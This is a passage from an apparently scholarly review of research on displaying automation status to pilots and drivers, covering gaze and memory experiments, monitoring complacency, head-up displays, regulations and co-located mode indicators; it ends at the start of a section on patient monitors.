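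Luo and Franchak measured the change over a wider range of angles. They asked 48 students to copy patterns of eight magnets from a stand placed 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees to one side. Each student worked at one angle for 16 trials and could look at the pattern as often as they liked. The table gives the average number of looks per pattern.

| Angle of the pattern | Looks in the first trial | Looks in the last trial |
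|---|---|---|
| 45° | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| 90° | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 135° | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 180° | 7.5 | 4.8 |

Students at 45 degrees looked significantly more often than those at any other angle, while the three larger angles did not differ reliably from one another. Each group had only 9 to 15 people, so the experiment could have missed smaller differences. Students also looked less often as they practiced, including at the nearest position. A designer who measures looks on the first day with a new layout may therefore overestimate how often people will look once they are used to it.

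Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, found a more gradual trade-off in virtual reality. Their 24 participants copied arrangements of eight objects and had to know what each object was and where it went. When the original was straight ahead, they most often relied on one of these facts at a time, looking once to choose an object and again to place it. When it was 135 degrees away, they held about two facts in memory on average. The increase was steady, with no sudden jump at the point where head movements began. *Regulating Memory Use* notes that even young children adjust in a similar way.

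Even a small amount of effort can discourage people from looking at a display. Warden and colleagues recount that Gray and Fu (2004) gave people a simulated programming task and found that they would rely on imperfect memory to avoid a mouse click or an eye movement. In Gray and Fu's account, people have no built-in preference for looking or remembering and choose whichever takes less effort, without deliberating, even if the difference is slight and they make more mistakes as a result.

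This could partly explain why pilots neglect the mode annunciator. A pilot who remembers selecting a mode can judge which mode is active without moving their eyes, and that judgment is nearly always right while the automation works as expected.

Monitoring differs from copying, though, because what the operator is tracking can change. The magnets stay where they are, so a copier's memory can be wrong only if the copier misread or forgot something. An autopilot can change mode after the pilot last looked, while the pilot still clearly remembers the old one. The purpose of monitoring is to find such changes, which even a perfect memory cannot reveal.

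The copying results also suggest that people are not especially reluctant to look. Draschkow and colleagues found that participants who relied more on memory finished faster, up to about two or three facts, so most people were looking more often than was efficient. They did so because each look gave them information they needed for their next move. Checking an automated indicator takes less effort when it is closer, but the operator's next action still seldom depends on what it shows.

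### Whether nearness restores the detection of failures

In the early complacency experiments, including the one from 1993, the automated gauges were at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the middle. The layout might therefore have caused the poor detection of failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by moving the automated task to the centre.

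Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks as in 1993, with only the gauge monitoring automated. For six of them, the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5%. For the other six, it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. In the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the experimenters switched off the automation to simulate a complete failure.

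As before, participants monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. The researchers found no sign that participants were trading performance on one task for another, or accuracy for speed. They concluded that putting an automated task in the centre cannot prevent these monitoring failures.

The two groups also differed in how many automation failures they met. At 87.5% reliability, the automation leaves 12.5% of malfunctions to the operator. If the variable group spent equal time at each reliability level, the automation left them 28%, more than twice as many. In SEEV terms, the variable group had higher expectancy, which seems to have mattered more than having the gauges in the middle of the screen.

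A gauge in the centre of the display is not necessarily near the main task. Whatever was in the centre before has to move outwards, and an operator working on it there still has to look away to see the gauge. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, avoided this problem by superimposing the automated gauges on the tracking task, so that participants looking at the target were already looking towards the gauges. The complacency effect remained even though the distance between the two tasks was close to zero.

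This result is stronger evidence against the idea that moving gauges closer solves the problem, because distance can hardly be to blame when the gauges lie on top of the manual task. Participants may have attended to the target and ignored the symbols in the same place, much as viewers in the gorilla experiment ignored something in plain sight. But superimposed displays also create clutter, which Warden and colleagues describe as the tradeoff for reducing eye movements, and overlapping symbols are harder to read. Clutter might have cancelled some of the benefit of nearness, so the experiment cannot rule out that gauges beside the target would have worked better than gauges over it.

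Neither experiment shows that moving an indicator closer is useless. Singh and colleagues put the gauges in the centre for everyone, so their evidence about location comes from a comparison with earlier studies of different people. They directly compared constant and variable reliability. The difference between those conditions persisted, but central gauges could still have helped both groups somewhat.

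The samples were also too small to detect a modest gain. Suppose, for illustration, that individuals' detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between the averages of two groups of six people would then have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 26 points. If a central position had raised detection from the 33% of the 1993 experiment to 50%, a comparison of this size could easily have missed it. That 17-point gain might be very useful to a designer. Detection would remain far below the 82% that people achieved with variable reliability in 1993, however, so the claim that moving the gauges does not *prevent* complacency would still hold.

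Both conclusions are also limited because they rest on how well people detected failures, not on recordings of their eye movements. Participants with central gauges may have looked at them more often than before but taken little in, or they may have looked as rarely as ever. In the first case, moving the gauges closer could help no further, and the designer would need to work on what the gauges convey. In the second, operators did not want the information enough to make even a short eye movement. The superimposed gauges are harder still to interpret, because eye tracking cannot easily show which of two overlapping things a person is attending to.

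*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes a third experiment, in which eleven qualified pilots tracked a target, monitored aircraft systems and acquired other targets in a flight simulation. When the computer took over target acquisition, the target-acquisition display moved near the systems-monitoring display, far from it, or to a neutral position. The researchers expected the near position to be best because the pilots could then monitor both displays in one place.

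With automation, the pilots tracked more accurately and responded to the systems faster than when they did everything by hand, but location did not have the expected benefit. The researchers still argue for the near position, because it was the only one that improved both performance and perceived workload. This is weak support, because an improvement can be significant in one position and just miss significance in another without the two positions differing significantly. With eleven pilots, that can easily happen by chance. The near position was also near another display that the pilots were monitoring, not near the manual tracking task. The experiment is therefore more relevant to whether designers should group similar displays than to whether they should move an automated indicator into the operator's main line of sight.

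### How to tell whether effort is the cause

A new layout is expensive, so a designer should first find out whether the effort of looking keeps operators from checking an indicator. The simplest test is to compare how often operators look at two indicators at the same distance from the main task, one for something they control by hand and one for something the automation controls. If they often look at the manual one and seldom at the automated one, distance alone cannot explain the neglect, because looking at either requires the same movement. If they neglect both, position is a plausible cause.

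The 747 experiment provides a rough version of this comparison, because the pilots neglected the mode annunciator but not the airspeed and altitude on the same screen. However, airspeed and altitude also change more often, which could explain the difference. The experiment by Foroughi and colleagues placed three displays side by side, but all three were automated, so it doesn't answer the question either.

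A better test uses a single gauge and changes who is responsible for it. In one run, the operator has to find and correct every malfunction. In another, the automation corrects most of them and the operator catches the rest. The gauge keeps its position, size and lettering. The experimenter can also schedule the same malfunctions in both runs, so that the gauge does not move more when the operator is in charge.

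Even this comparison can mislead if the designer tests only one distance. Operators may turn their heads for a task they have to do but not for one they can skip. They would then look often at a distant manual gauge and rarely at a distant automated one, and the designer would wrongly conclude that distance did not matter. The designer can avoid this mistake by testing the gauge at two distances under both manual and automated control. The table gives invented results, in looks per minute, for two groups of operators.

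| Group | Manual, far | Manual, near | Automated, far | Automated, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

When the gauge is far away, automation reduces looks at it from eight a minute to two in both groups. Moving the gauge closer recovers only one of the six lost looks in group A, so the designer should spend the money on something else there, but it recovers all six in group B. The operators in group B were willing to check the automation, but the distance to the gauge discouraged them.

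The designer should record detected failures as well as looks. If operators look at the gauge more but don't detect more failures, the move has helped as much as it can, and the remaining problem is what they understand from the gauge or how much attention they give it. Running the test over several sessions is also worthwhile, because looks declined so much in only 16 trials of copying magnets.

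### What official rules require

Designers of aircraft and cars are limited in where they can put status indicators. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives guidance on electronic displays in Advisory Circular 25-11B (2014), which is not binding but describes an accepted way of meeting the regulations. The circular defines a primary field of view as the area that a pilot can see in central vision by moving only the eyes. The best part of this area extends 15 degrees to either side of the normal line of sight, and the outer limit is 35 degrees to either side. This limit exceeds the 20 or 25 degrees at which Warden and colleagues expect head movements to begin.

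The circular mainly recommends showing autopilot and flight director modes in a consistent place, because pilots take longer to interpret information and make more mistakes when its location changes. Section 25.1329, the binding regulation on flight guidance systems, requires an indication of the current mode, including any armed modes and automatic changes, that each pilot can see. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. This addresses part of Mumaw's concern that mode selectors are separated from mode displays, since manufacturers cannot treat the switch position as proof of the current mode, but it does not bring the selectors and displays closer together.

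United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves until they ask the driver to take over. While the system is active, a dedicated visual signal must include an indication that the driver can easily perceive in peripheral vision, close to the direct line of sight to the road. The regulation gives a prominent part of the instrument cluster and the rim of the steering wheel as examples. This requirement is sensible because drivers may be looking at something else, and they can notice a signal in peripheral vision without deciding to check it. A lit rim can show whether the system is on, but not much about what the system is doing.

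Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and adjust speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. It requires these systems to inform the driver whether they are on standby, active or faulty, and to warn drivers who stop paying attention. It focuses more on what the driver must be told and on detecting inattention than on where to place a symbol.

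An inspector can check most of these position requirements with a drawing and a protractor. Meeting them ensures that operators can easily find the automation's status when they want to know it, but not that they will look.

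## Putting automation status on a head-up display

A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display that places symbols over the forward view, so a pilot looking at the runway already has the symbols in front of their eyes. This moves an indicator almost as close as possible to where the pilot is looking. The precedent is discouraging, because the complacency effect remained when Duley, Westerman and colleagues superimposed gauges on a tracking task. A HUD also poses a risk that a gauge on an instrument panel does not, because its symbols lie over the scene in which traffic and obstacles appear.

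### What a HUD changes

*Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994) describes a head-up display in which a cathode ray tube draws the symbols and a glass plate reflects them towards the pilot, who looks through the plate at the world outside. The optics make the light from the symbols parallel, so the eye focuses on them as if they were far away. With this design, the pilot does not have to look down at the instrument panel or refocus between far and near.

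Avoiding the eye movement probably matters more. Long measured 24 degrees between the attitude indicator and the outside view in one simulator, which is roughly the angle at which people start turning their heads. He reports that in Martin-Emerson and Wickens's (1992) HUD-like tasks, people could take in two items without moving their eyes if the items were within about 6.4 degrees of each other.

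A HUD therefore gives its full benefit only if the symbol is about that close to where the pilot is looking. The symbols in Long's experiment filled an area 14.7 degrees wide and 10.8 degrees high. A mode name in a corner of that area would be about 9 degrees from the centre, so a pilot looking through the middle of the display would still have to move their eyes to read it.

The evidence on refocusing is weaker. Weintraub, Haines and Randle timed decisions about airspeed, altitude and the state of the runway. People decided 80 to 90 milliseconds faster when they looked straight ahead at symbols that appeared far away, but the difference was not statistically significant.

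However, a HUD clutters the pilot's forward view. *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) mentions a military accident in which a pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The official report named the HUD as a contributing factor, suggesting that an overly bright display with too many symbols had probably held the pilot's attention.

A HUD also affects how often pilots look at the panel. In *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, eight Boeing 727 pilots flew simulated approaches in low visibility, some by hand and some with the autopilot. All but one kept looking through the HUD after descending below the clouds. If an airline installs a HUD but leaves the mode annunciator on the panel, pilots may well check the annunciator even less.

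### What pilots gain

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information head-up and head-down. People did better with a HUD on most tasks, except tracking (holding a flight path) during cruise and detecting events during final approach. The benefit was larger when people had to combine the display with the scene outside than when they needed only one of the two. Pilots following a glide path to a visible runway need to combine them, but they can read a mode name without looking outside.

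Many early comparisons exaggerated the benefit of position. As Long points out, they usually compared a modern computer-drawn HUD with old round dials at a different optical distance, so nobody could tell whether the position, the drawing or the focus had helped. He removed both confounds by projecting the same symbols, at the same distance, either over the outside scene or 13 degrees below it. Thirty-two pilots flew simulated instrument approaches in cloud, half of them with conventional guidance needles and half with conformal symbols, which overlie the objects they represent and move with them. The main conformal symbol was a drawn runway that lay over the real one.

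In cloud, pilots held the flight path more accurately with a head-up display (HUD) than with a head-down one, whether the symbols were conformal or conventional needles. Once the runway was visible, this advantage remained only for the conformal symbols. Position therefore accounts for part of the benefit of a HUD, but it helps with conventional symbols only when no outside scene is visible behind them.

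In *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) had twelve Airbus A320 captains, all with at least 500 hours of HUD experience, fly three emergencies in a full-motion simulator with and without a HUD. On an approach with one engine on fire, the captains strayed from the glide path by an average of 1.22 degrees with the HUD and 1.89 degrees without it, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. In a go-around after a windshear warning, their pitch error was 2.67 degrees with the HUD and 3.37 degrees without it, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Their landing speeds were about equally accurate with and without the HUD. Every captain flew without the HUD in the morning and with it in the afternoon, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

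These gains are mostly in flying by hand, not in supervising an autopilot. The captains rated their workload significantly lower with the HUD only in the engine fire, the approach they flew manually (36.5 points compared with 44.8). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the HUD reduces workload less when automation does most of the flying. The case for putting automation status on a HUD therefore depends on whether pilots notice it there and what else they then miss.

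### Slower responses to the unexpected

The worry about HUDs goes back to an experiment that Fischer, Haines and Price reported in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (1980). Eight airline pilots flew 18 simulated approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. At one point an obstacle appeared on the runway; Long identifies it as a wide-body jet taxiing into position for takeoff. The pilots took 4.13 seconds on average to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it, and two of them never saw the aircraft through the HUD. The pilots tracked their flight path better with the HUD in all conditions.

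This famous result rests on very little data. Long notes that an experimenter pointed out the obstacle to two of the pilots, which left four usable trials with the HUD and two without. Late in the approach, the HUD was the most accurate source of guidance, whereas pilots with conventional instruments did best by looking outside, so they had a reason to turn their attention to the runway earlier. When the guidance was wrong and the runway appeared to one side of where the HUD placed it, seven of the eight pilots reported abandoning the display and steering by what they saw outside.

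Two follow-up experiments that Long recounts gave mixed results. Larish and Wickens (1991) used the same symbols and optical distance for the head-up and head-down displays. Participants responded faster to a master warning with the symbols head-up, but more slowly to an unexpected windshear warning and to an aircraft on the runway. Wickens, Martin-Emerson and Larish (1993) repeated the experiment with a wider and more detailed outside view. Pilots took 22.5 seconds to respond to the aircraft on the runway with the symbols head-up and 16.3 seconds with them head-down, but the difference was not reliable. Such long times suggest that the pilots were unsure what they were seeing.

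Long's own experiment, which he and Wickens published in 1995, provides better evidence. On the last of 36 approaches, each pilot descended out of cloud while a wide-body jet taxied onto the runway. Pilots with the symbols head-up took significantly longer to break off the landing. Long excluded data from seven pilots, one who knew what was coming and six who said they had seen the jet but waited to see whether it would take off in time. The exclusions are understandable because the experiment was meant to measure noticing, but they left only 25 pilots, and the recorded times still included the time each pilot took to decide what to do.

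Twenty-seven of the 32 pilots preferred the head-up position, including all 16 who saw conformal symbols. Designers should not treat such preferences as evidence of safety, because pilots cannot report events they never noticed.

One test in a real aircraft had the opposite result. Richard Newman, whose company evaluated a HUD for the FAA, told Long about approaches in a Beechcraft King Air with a HUD only on the left side. The left-seat pilots noticed runway incursions faster than the right-seat pilots, and the difference was statistically significant. Long suggests that glowing symbols are easier to distinguish from real scenery than from computer-drawn scenery, which is a reasonable objection to the simulator studies. But the details of the test are proprietary, and the two pilots had different jobs as well as different displays, so the result is inconclusive.

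### Two analyses that disagree

Fadden and colleagues found that the HUD's cost on final approach appeared only when events were entirely unexpected. A 2009 analysis by Wickens and colleagues pooled simulator studies of unexpected events and suggests the opposite. The table gives the percentage of events that pilots missed, with the data divided one way in the first two rows and another way in the last two.

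| Events | With a HUD | Without a HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| In the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First or only surprise | 37% | 48% |
| Later, less surprising | 40% | 28% |

The differences for outside events and for less surprising events are statistically significant, while the other two are not. So in this analysis the HUD put pilots at a disadvantage for events they had some reason to anticipate and, if anything, helped them with first surprises.

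Wickens and colleagues identify a confound that could explain the apparent benefit of the HUD. Some of the studies without a HUD used a flight-path tunnel on the instrument panel, which draws pilots' eyes down, and none of the HUD studies did. Pilots missed 55% of first surprises outside the window when flying with the tunnel and 33% without it. If a HUD made no difference and two-thirds of the first surprises in the no-HUD group occurred with a tunnel, that group would miss about 48% of them, which is the observed figure. This is only a rough check, because the 55% and 33% cover only events outside the window, but the tunnel's effect is clearly large enough to have hidden a cost of the HUD.

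The tunnel is less likely to explain the gap between 40% and 28%, since few of the less surprising events occurred with one. However, other differences between the studies could explain it. Fadden and colleagues used only studies that compared the two positions directly. Wickens and colleagues also included studies that tested only one display, so if the HUD studies happened to use events that were harder to see, the HUD would look worse than it is. Wickens and colleagues were mainly testing a model of noticing, and they acknowledge that they would have controlled the comparison more strictly if they had set out to measure the effect of HUDs.

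The two analyses may also conflict less than they seem to, because they count different kinds of events as "expected". In the earlier HUD research, expected events include the runway coming into view, which pilots actively look for on every approach. In the 2009 analysis, even the less surprising events are unannounced failures or intrusions. A HUD could therefore help pilots find what they are searching for while making them worse at noticing anything else.

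The two studies also measured different outcomes. Long measured how late pilots responded, while the 2009 analysis counted the events they missed. A two-second delay can matter a great deal on a runway without changing the miss rate. Since Long's experiment compared the same symbols in two positions and tested pilots' response to a first surprise, it is safer to assume that a HUD can delay responses to such events than to rely on the reversed figures in the pooled data.

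### Whether pilots notice a change on the HUD itself

No event in the 2009 data appeared on the HUD, so the 46% and 51% figures for cockpit events don't measure whether a pilot would notice a mode change there.

Zheng and colleagues cite a study that seems more relevant, in which twelve pilots missed 9 of 36 alerts during approach and landing. The study is by Hofer and others, and is apparently the 2001 work by Hofer, Braune, Boucek and Pfaff that Wickens and colleagues list among controlled studies of where an event appears. Zheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that pilots have to switch attention between the HUD and the outside scene, but they do not specify where the alerts appeared or give a miss rate without a HUD. With only 36 alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 41%, and the uncertainty is greater because each pilot contributed several alerts. The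 result shows that pilots with a HUD can miss alerts fairly often, but it should not be used as the miss rate for status on the HUD.

Their own experiment compared alerts in different places. The HUD could show only one colour, so its windshear warning used flashing and position instead of the red used on the instrument panel. The captains responded to this warning in 3.56 seconds with the HUD and 3.61 seconds without it. The engine fire and landing gear alerts required them to look away from the HUD, and they responded to these more slowly with the HUD than without it, taking 3.98 seconds rather than 3.57 for the fire and 5.42 rather than 4.69 for the gear.

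This supports putting urgent information on the HUD when pilots are using one, because they were slower only when alerts appeared elsewhere. But windshear warnings usually come with a distinctive voice or tone, which would have alerted the captains wherever they were looking, whereas a mode change is usually shown by a few letters with no sound. Even on the HUD, the windshear warning produced no real improvement over the panel.

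Wickens and Ververs come closer to testing silent changes. Their twenty pilots flew a simulated cruise and followed commands for new headings, speeds and altitudes, which appeared as numbers in small boxes beside the instruments. They also had to report other aircraft. In the first experiment, pilots detected the new commands better head-down and the other aircraft better head-up. But the head-down symbols were at least 80 times as bright as their black background, while the head-up symbols differed only slightly in brightness from the sky and ground behind them. At the brightest setting in clear weather, the ratio was 1.35 to 1.

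In a second experiment with a more realistic simulator, Wickens and Ververs gave the HUD and the panel equal contrast. Pilots then detected both the commands and the other aircraft better with the HUD. A pilot can therefore notice small text changes more readily on a HUD than on a panel, if the text stands out clearly from the background. An assessor should check that it does so against bright cloud or snow as well as in a dim simulator.

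But these pilots knew that something would happen every few seconds. The design of the first experiment gave each pilot 288 events, 5 to 30 seconds apart, with three-quarters of them on the display. A working autopilot may stay in the same mode for an hour. The contrast between the master warning and the windshear warning in Larish and Wickens's results suggests that the advantage could disappear, or even reverse, when the pilot has little reason to expect a change.

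The airspeed readout in Long's experiment is also comparable to a mode name, since both are a few characters with no counterpart in the outside scene. Pilots had to hold exactly 90 knots. In cloud, the readout's position made no significant difference to their accuracy. Once the runway was visible, they held their speed less accurately with the readout head-up than with it head-down, so the head-up readout was apparently harder to use against a detailed scene. If the same is true of mode names, a HUD would help least in the last part of the approach, when the pilot has the least time to correct a wrong mode.

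### Why people miss what they are looking through

Psychologists have two main explanations for these failures, and they lead to different designs. In the first, attention works like a spotlight that covers a region of the visual field, and people process anything inside that region whether or not they want to. Long cites experiments in which an irrelevant item within one degree of a target slowed responses. A HUD symbol that lies over a distant aircraft would interfere with responses to the aircraft in the same way. Long also describes an experiment in which people flew low along a path in the outside world while a HUD showed their altitude. They followed the path less well when the altitude was in the most central position than when it was further away. On this account, the designer should keep symbols a little to one side of where important events occur.

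The second explanation is that people attend to objects. The visual system first groups parts of the scene that share contours, colour or motion, and then examines one group at a time. People take in the features of one object faster than features spread across two. HUD symbols usually have one colour and stay still relative to the aircraft while the world moves behind them, so they form their own group. A pilot who attends to that group can ignore the scene even though it occupies the same place. Neisser and Becklen (1975) superimposed films of two games on one screen, and people who followed one game were very poor at noticing events in the other, even obvious ones. Long cites a later study in which practice made people better at following two superimposed images.

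Kramer and Jacobson (1991) tested both explanations together. An irrelevant item stopped interfering when it belonged to a different object from the target, even when the two were only a quarter of a degree apart. They concluded that objects and regions both matter and that regions matter more. On a HUD, this separation helps pilots ignore the symbols when they want to, but it is harmful when something important happens in the group they are ignoring.

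Stokes and Wickens (1988) proposed scanning habits as a third reason. Pilots who look down at a panel know they cannot see outside, so they keep to a strict routine of looking back up. With a HUD, they always face the outside scene and may feel they are monitoring it, so the routine lapses. Eye tracking is of limited help in testing this because the symbols overlap the scene.

The task pilots perform with the symbols may also matter more than the number of symbols. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024), 18 military pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft level in cloud. In some runs they also had to keep a moving target inside a circle by turning their heads, as they would with a helmet-mounted display. The pilots rolled the aircraft the wrong way an average of 2.8 times without the second task, 3.9 times with a large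 circle and 4.9 times with a small one. The large circle was so easy that they kept the target inside it almost all the time. Adding about 54 irrelevant symbols had no effect on either task.

Since this was a helmet display with no outside scene, it cannot show how clutter affects the detection of traffic. But it suggests that designers should consider which symbol the pilot is following as well as the total number of symbols. On a HUD, that symbol is usually the flight-path guidance. A pilot who is steering by it may neglect a mode name on the same display, much as they neglect the world outside. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot is not steering by hand, so the guidance may compete less for attention, although these experiments do not test that.

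### Conformal symbols and less clutter

If people attend to objects, a designer can reduce the drawbacks of a HUD by using conformal symbols, which form part of the objects in the scene. Fadden and colleagues found that these symbols had an advantage over other HUD symbols. In Long's experiment, conformal symbols preserved the head-up advantage in holding the flight path after the runway appeared.

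It is less certain that conformal symbols also help pilots notice unexpected events. Among the 14 remaining pilots with guidance needles, those flying head-up responded later to the jet on the runway, and the delay just missed statistical significance. Among the 11 with conformal symbols, the delay was far from significant. Long takes this as a sign that conformal symbols reduce the problem, but the two delays did not differ significantly, and elsewhere he describes them as about equal. The experiment was too small to settle the question. A drawn runway could also hold a pilot's attention on its outline without making an aircraft on the runway easier to see.

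Most automation status cannot be conformal because, like the mode label VNAV ALT, it matches nothing in the landscape that it could be drawn over. A designer can instead draw the result of a mode conformally, such as the point on the ground towards which the autopilot is steering. A pilot could compare that point directly with the runway, without having to remember what an abbreviation means. This would help with a mode that is taking the aircraft to the wrong place now, but not with one like VNAV ALT, whose effect appears only later.

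Scene-linked symbols extend the idea to information that has no natural counterpart in the outside scene. The designer draws a value as if it were fixed to a place in the landscape, such as the altitude on a signboard beside the flight path, so that it moves with the scene. In principle, the pilot can then attend to the number and the scene as one group. The drawback for automation status is that the symbol leaves the display when the aircraft turns or flies past it. The FAA expects autopilot modes to appear in a consistent place.

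The other remedy is to show less. When Wickens and Ververs added extra information to the display, pilots became worse at detecting both commands and traffic, in either position. Traffic detection suffered less when the extra information was dimmer than the rest. Dimming suits a mode name that has not changed for a long time, because the pilot can still read it and it interferes less with the view. But dimmed text is also harder to notice, so it would have to brighten again whenever the mode changed. A HUD should show only what is useful enough to justify the added clutter, which probably rules out a full copy of the mode annunciator. The mode changes most worth showing are those that a pilot has to catch within seconds while looking outside, such as an autothrottle that disconnects during takeoff.

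### HUDs in assisted and automated cars

Much of the argument for HUDs in cars comes from aviation. *Head-Up Displays*, a review of their use in cars, says they reduce scanning and eye and head movements, citing Martin-Emerson and Wickens (1997), and suggests that instruments near the line of sight may help people detect events outside. But in a study by Ward, Parkes and Lindsay (1995), described by Wickens and Ververs, drivers with a HUD responded significantly more slowly than drivers without one when the car in front stopped abruptly. The study compared having a HUD with having none, so it does not show whether the same information on the dashboard would have been better or worse.

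The finding matters most for assisted driving, in which the driver still has to watch the road. A driver who checks a status symbol on the windscreen keeps their eyes closer to the road than one who looks down at the instrument cluster. But the symbol still has to be informative. In the simulator study by Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, the car failed to respond to a speed sign and a construction barrier while its status symbol stayed green. On a HUD, that symbol would have been just as misleading, and it would have been in front of the driver when they needed to look at the barrier.

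A conformal display could draw a frame around each vehicle or obstacle that the system has detected. If a barrier had no frame, the driver could tell that the car was unlikely to brake for it. But the driver would have to notice that the frame was missing, and in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people overlooked automation's omissions far more often than its false alarms. A developer would need to test whether drivers spot an unframed hazard at least as quickly when other objects are framed as when the display shows no frames.

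When an automated car does not require drivers to watch the road, they may be looking at a tablet well below the windscreen. The position of a HUD is then no advantage, because they have to look up to see it. A lit steering wheel rim may be closer to where they are looking.

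## Combining automation status with the data it controls

A mode name on a HUD is still a separate item the pilot must decide to read. A designer can instead attach the automation's status to a number the pilot reads anyway. The 747 pilots looked at the primary flight display far more than at the mode annunciator at the top of it, so a status mark on the airspeed or altitude would have been where they were looking much more often.

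Co-located status is a smaller change than an integrated display. The designer leaves each value as it was and shows the status beside or on it, for example the autopilot's altitude mode next to the altitude it holds. An integrated display merges several related values in one place or one object. In the attitude indicator, for example, a single moving horizon shows both how far the nose is up or down and how far the wings are tilted, which pilots need together to fly a level turn. However, merging values may make it harder for the operator to read one alone.

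### When closeness helps and when it hurts

The usual guide to these choices is the proximity compatibility principle. In *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995), Wickens and Carswell state that displays relevant to the same task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), Andre and Wickens count items as close if they are near each other on the screen, share a colour or a format, or belong to one object.

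Placing values close together should help when one decision depends on several of them, as when a pilot judges the danger of a stall from airspeed, bank and flap setting. It should hurt when the operator needs only one value, because the neighbouring values are distracting. Andre and Wickens describe a 1974 experiment by Eriksen and Eriksen in which people responded to a central letter and tried to ignore the letters around it. Letters that called for the opposite response slowed people down, especially when they were closest to the central letter.

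Separating related information can also make it harder to combine. In *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information*, Wickens and Vincow (1993) showed people tables that listed the cost, amount and other attributes of utilities such as gas and electricity. People answered questions that required a single figure, a simple combination of figures or, in the hardest cases, multiplication or division. Spreading the relevant figures across several panels of the table, instead of putting them in one, reduced accuracy only on the hardest questions. Wickens and Vincow think that searching for the next figure interferes with remembering the previous ones and working on them.

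Comparing a mode with an altitude is much easier than dividing one number by another, so this result suggests that a pilot who reads both should make few mistakes even if they are some distance apart. Placing the status next to the value is therefore more likely to help by getting pilots to see the status than by helping them combine the two.

Andre and Wickens tested the principle with the stall task in three experiments. For 1.5 seconds, participants saw a set of dials, three of which showed airspeed, bank and flap setting. They then estimated the likelihood of a stall or, in a quarter of the trials, recalled one of the readings. Colour had the predicted effects, but the distance between the relevant dials did not. In the first two experiments, the display also contained two irrelevant dials, and performance on both tasks depended mostly on how close these were to the relevant ones.

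A designer may therefore gain more by clearing space around a group of related values than by moving the values closer together. This complicates co-location, because a status mark next to the altitude is clutter for a pilot who only wants to read the altitude. Designers can instead use a shared colour to link related items. Andre and Wickens describe an earlier experiment in which a shared colour sped up comparisons as much as nearness did, and combining the two brought no further gain. Colour is useful for a value such as airspeed, which pilots use with some instruments for navigation and with others for stability, and which cannot be next to all of them.

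*Pilot Performance and Eye Movement Activity with Varying Levels of Display Integration* (Stark, 2004) found both halves of the principle in a simulated airliner. Sixteen commercial pilots flew approaches in cloud with a more integrated and a less integrated layout. They kept to the lateral and vertical path better with the more integrated layout, but held their airspeed better with the less integrated one. Yet they looked at the airspeed indicator more often with the more integrated layout, perhaps because it was harder to read among its neighbours or because they were checking the results of their corrections. A designer who had measured only how often pilots looked at the indicator would have concluded that integration improved airspeed monitoring.

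### Marking the numbers that the automation controls

On a conventional Boeing 777 display, a pilot has to work out from several labels whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot first reads the autothrottle mode. SPD means that the autothrottle is controlling the speed, whereas HOLD and THR mean that it is engaged but not controlling the speed. If the mode is HOLD or THR, the pilot has to read the pitch mode too, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the pitch mode is FLCH SPD or VNAV SPD, the pilot still has to check a third field to confirm that the autopilot is engaged.

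Under the proximity compatibility principle, the information needed for this chain of inference should be displayed close together. The inference also matters for safety. In July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco after the crew failed to correctly perceive or understand several mode changes.

In 2018, researchers tested a display that keeps the mode names and adds a green border around each value that the automation is controlling. Twelve qualified pilots and eight aerospace engineers watched five flight scenarios in a simulated 777 cockpit and called out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every mode change.

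With the borders, participants' fixations were significantly shorter and they rated their workload lower. Pupil size, another indicator of workload, did not differ significantly. The researchers used heat maps to show where participants looked, without giving dwell shares. They recorded the mode callouts but published no detection rates, so the experiment does not show whether the borders helped anyone notice a mode change.

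The shorter fixations are also ambiguous. The researchers interpret them as a sign that the new display was easier to understand, which fits the lower workload ratings. But pilots' glances at mode names are already very short, and in the study by Diez and colleagues, longer looks tended to go with better recall. Shorter fixations are an improvement only if people take in at least as much information. Participants also knew they had to report mode changes, and the researchers asked them to report the change in the text whether or not they understood it.

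A border shows what the automation controls but not what it will do next. In the 747 flight, the automation was holding the altitude both before and after the switch to VNAV ALT, so a border around the altitude would presumably have looked the same in both modes. The pilots needed to know that the aircraft would not start down at the planned point. A designer could show this on the navigation display, which the pilots looked at often, by marking the planned descent point when the active mode will not start the descent there. This would show the mode's status at the part of the flight it affects, but nobody seems to have tested such a mark on pilots who miss VNAV ALT.

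The choice of value also matters in the Bristol takeoff, where the autothrottle did not move the thrust levers. The pilot would have learned little from a mark on the airspeed, since the aircraft was accelerating as aircraft do on takeoff. The designer would have to put the status beside the fan speed, ideally with the target speed next to the actual one. The pilot could then see the failure without knowing what an armed autothrottle does.

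### Integrated patient monitors

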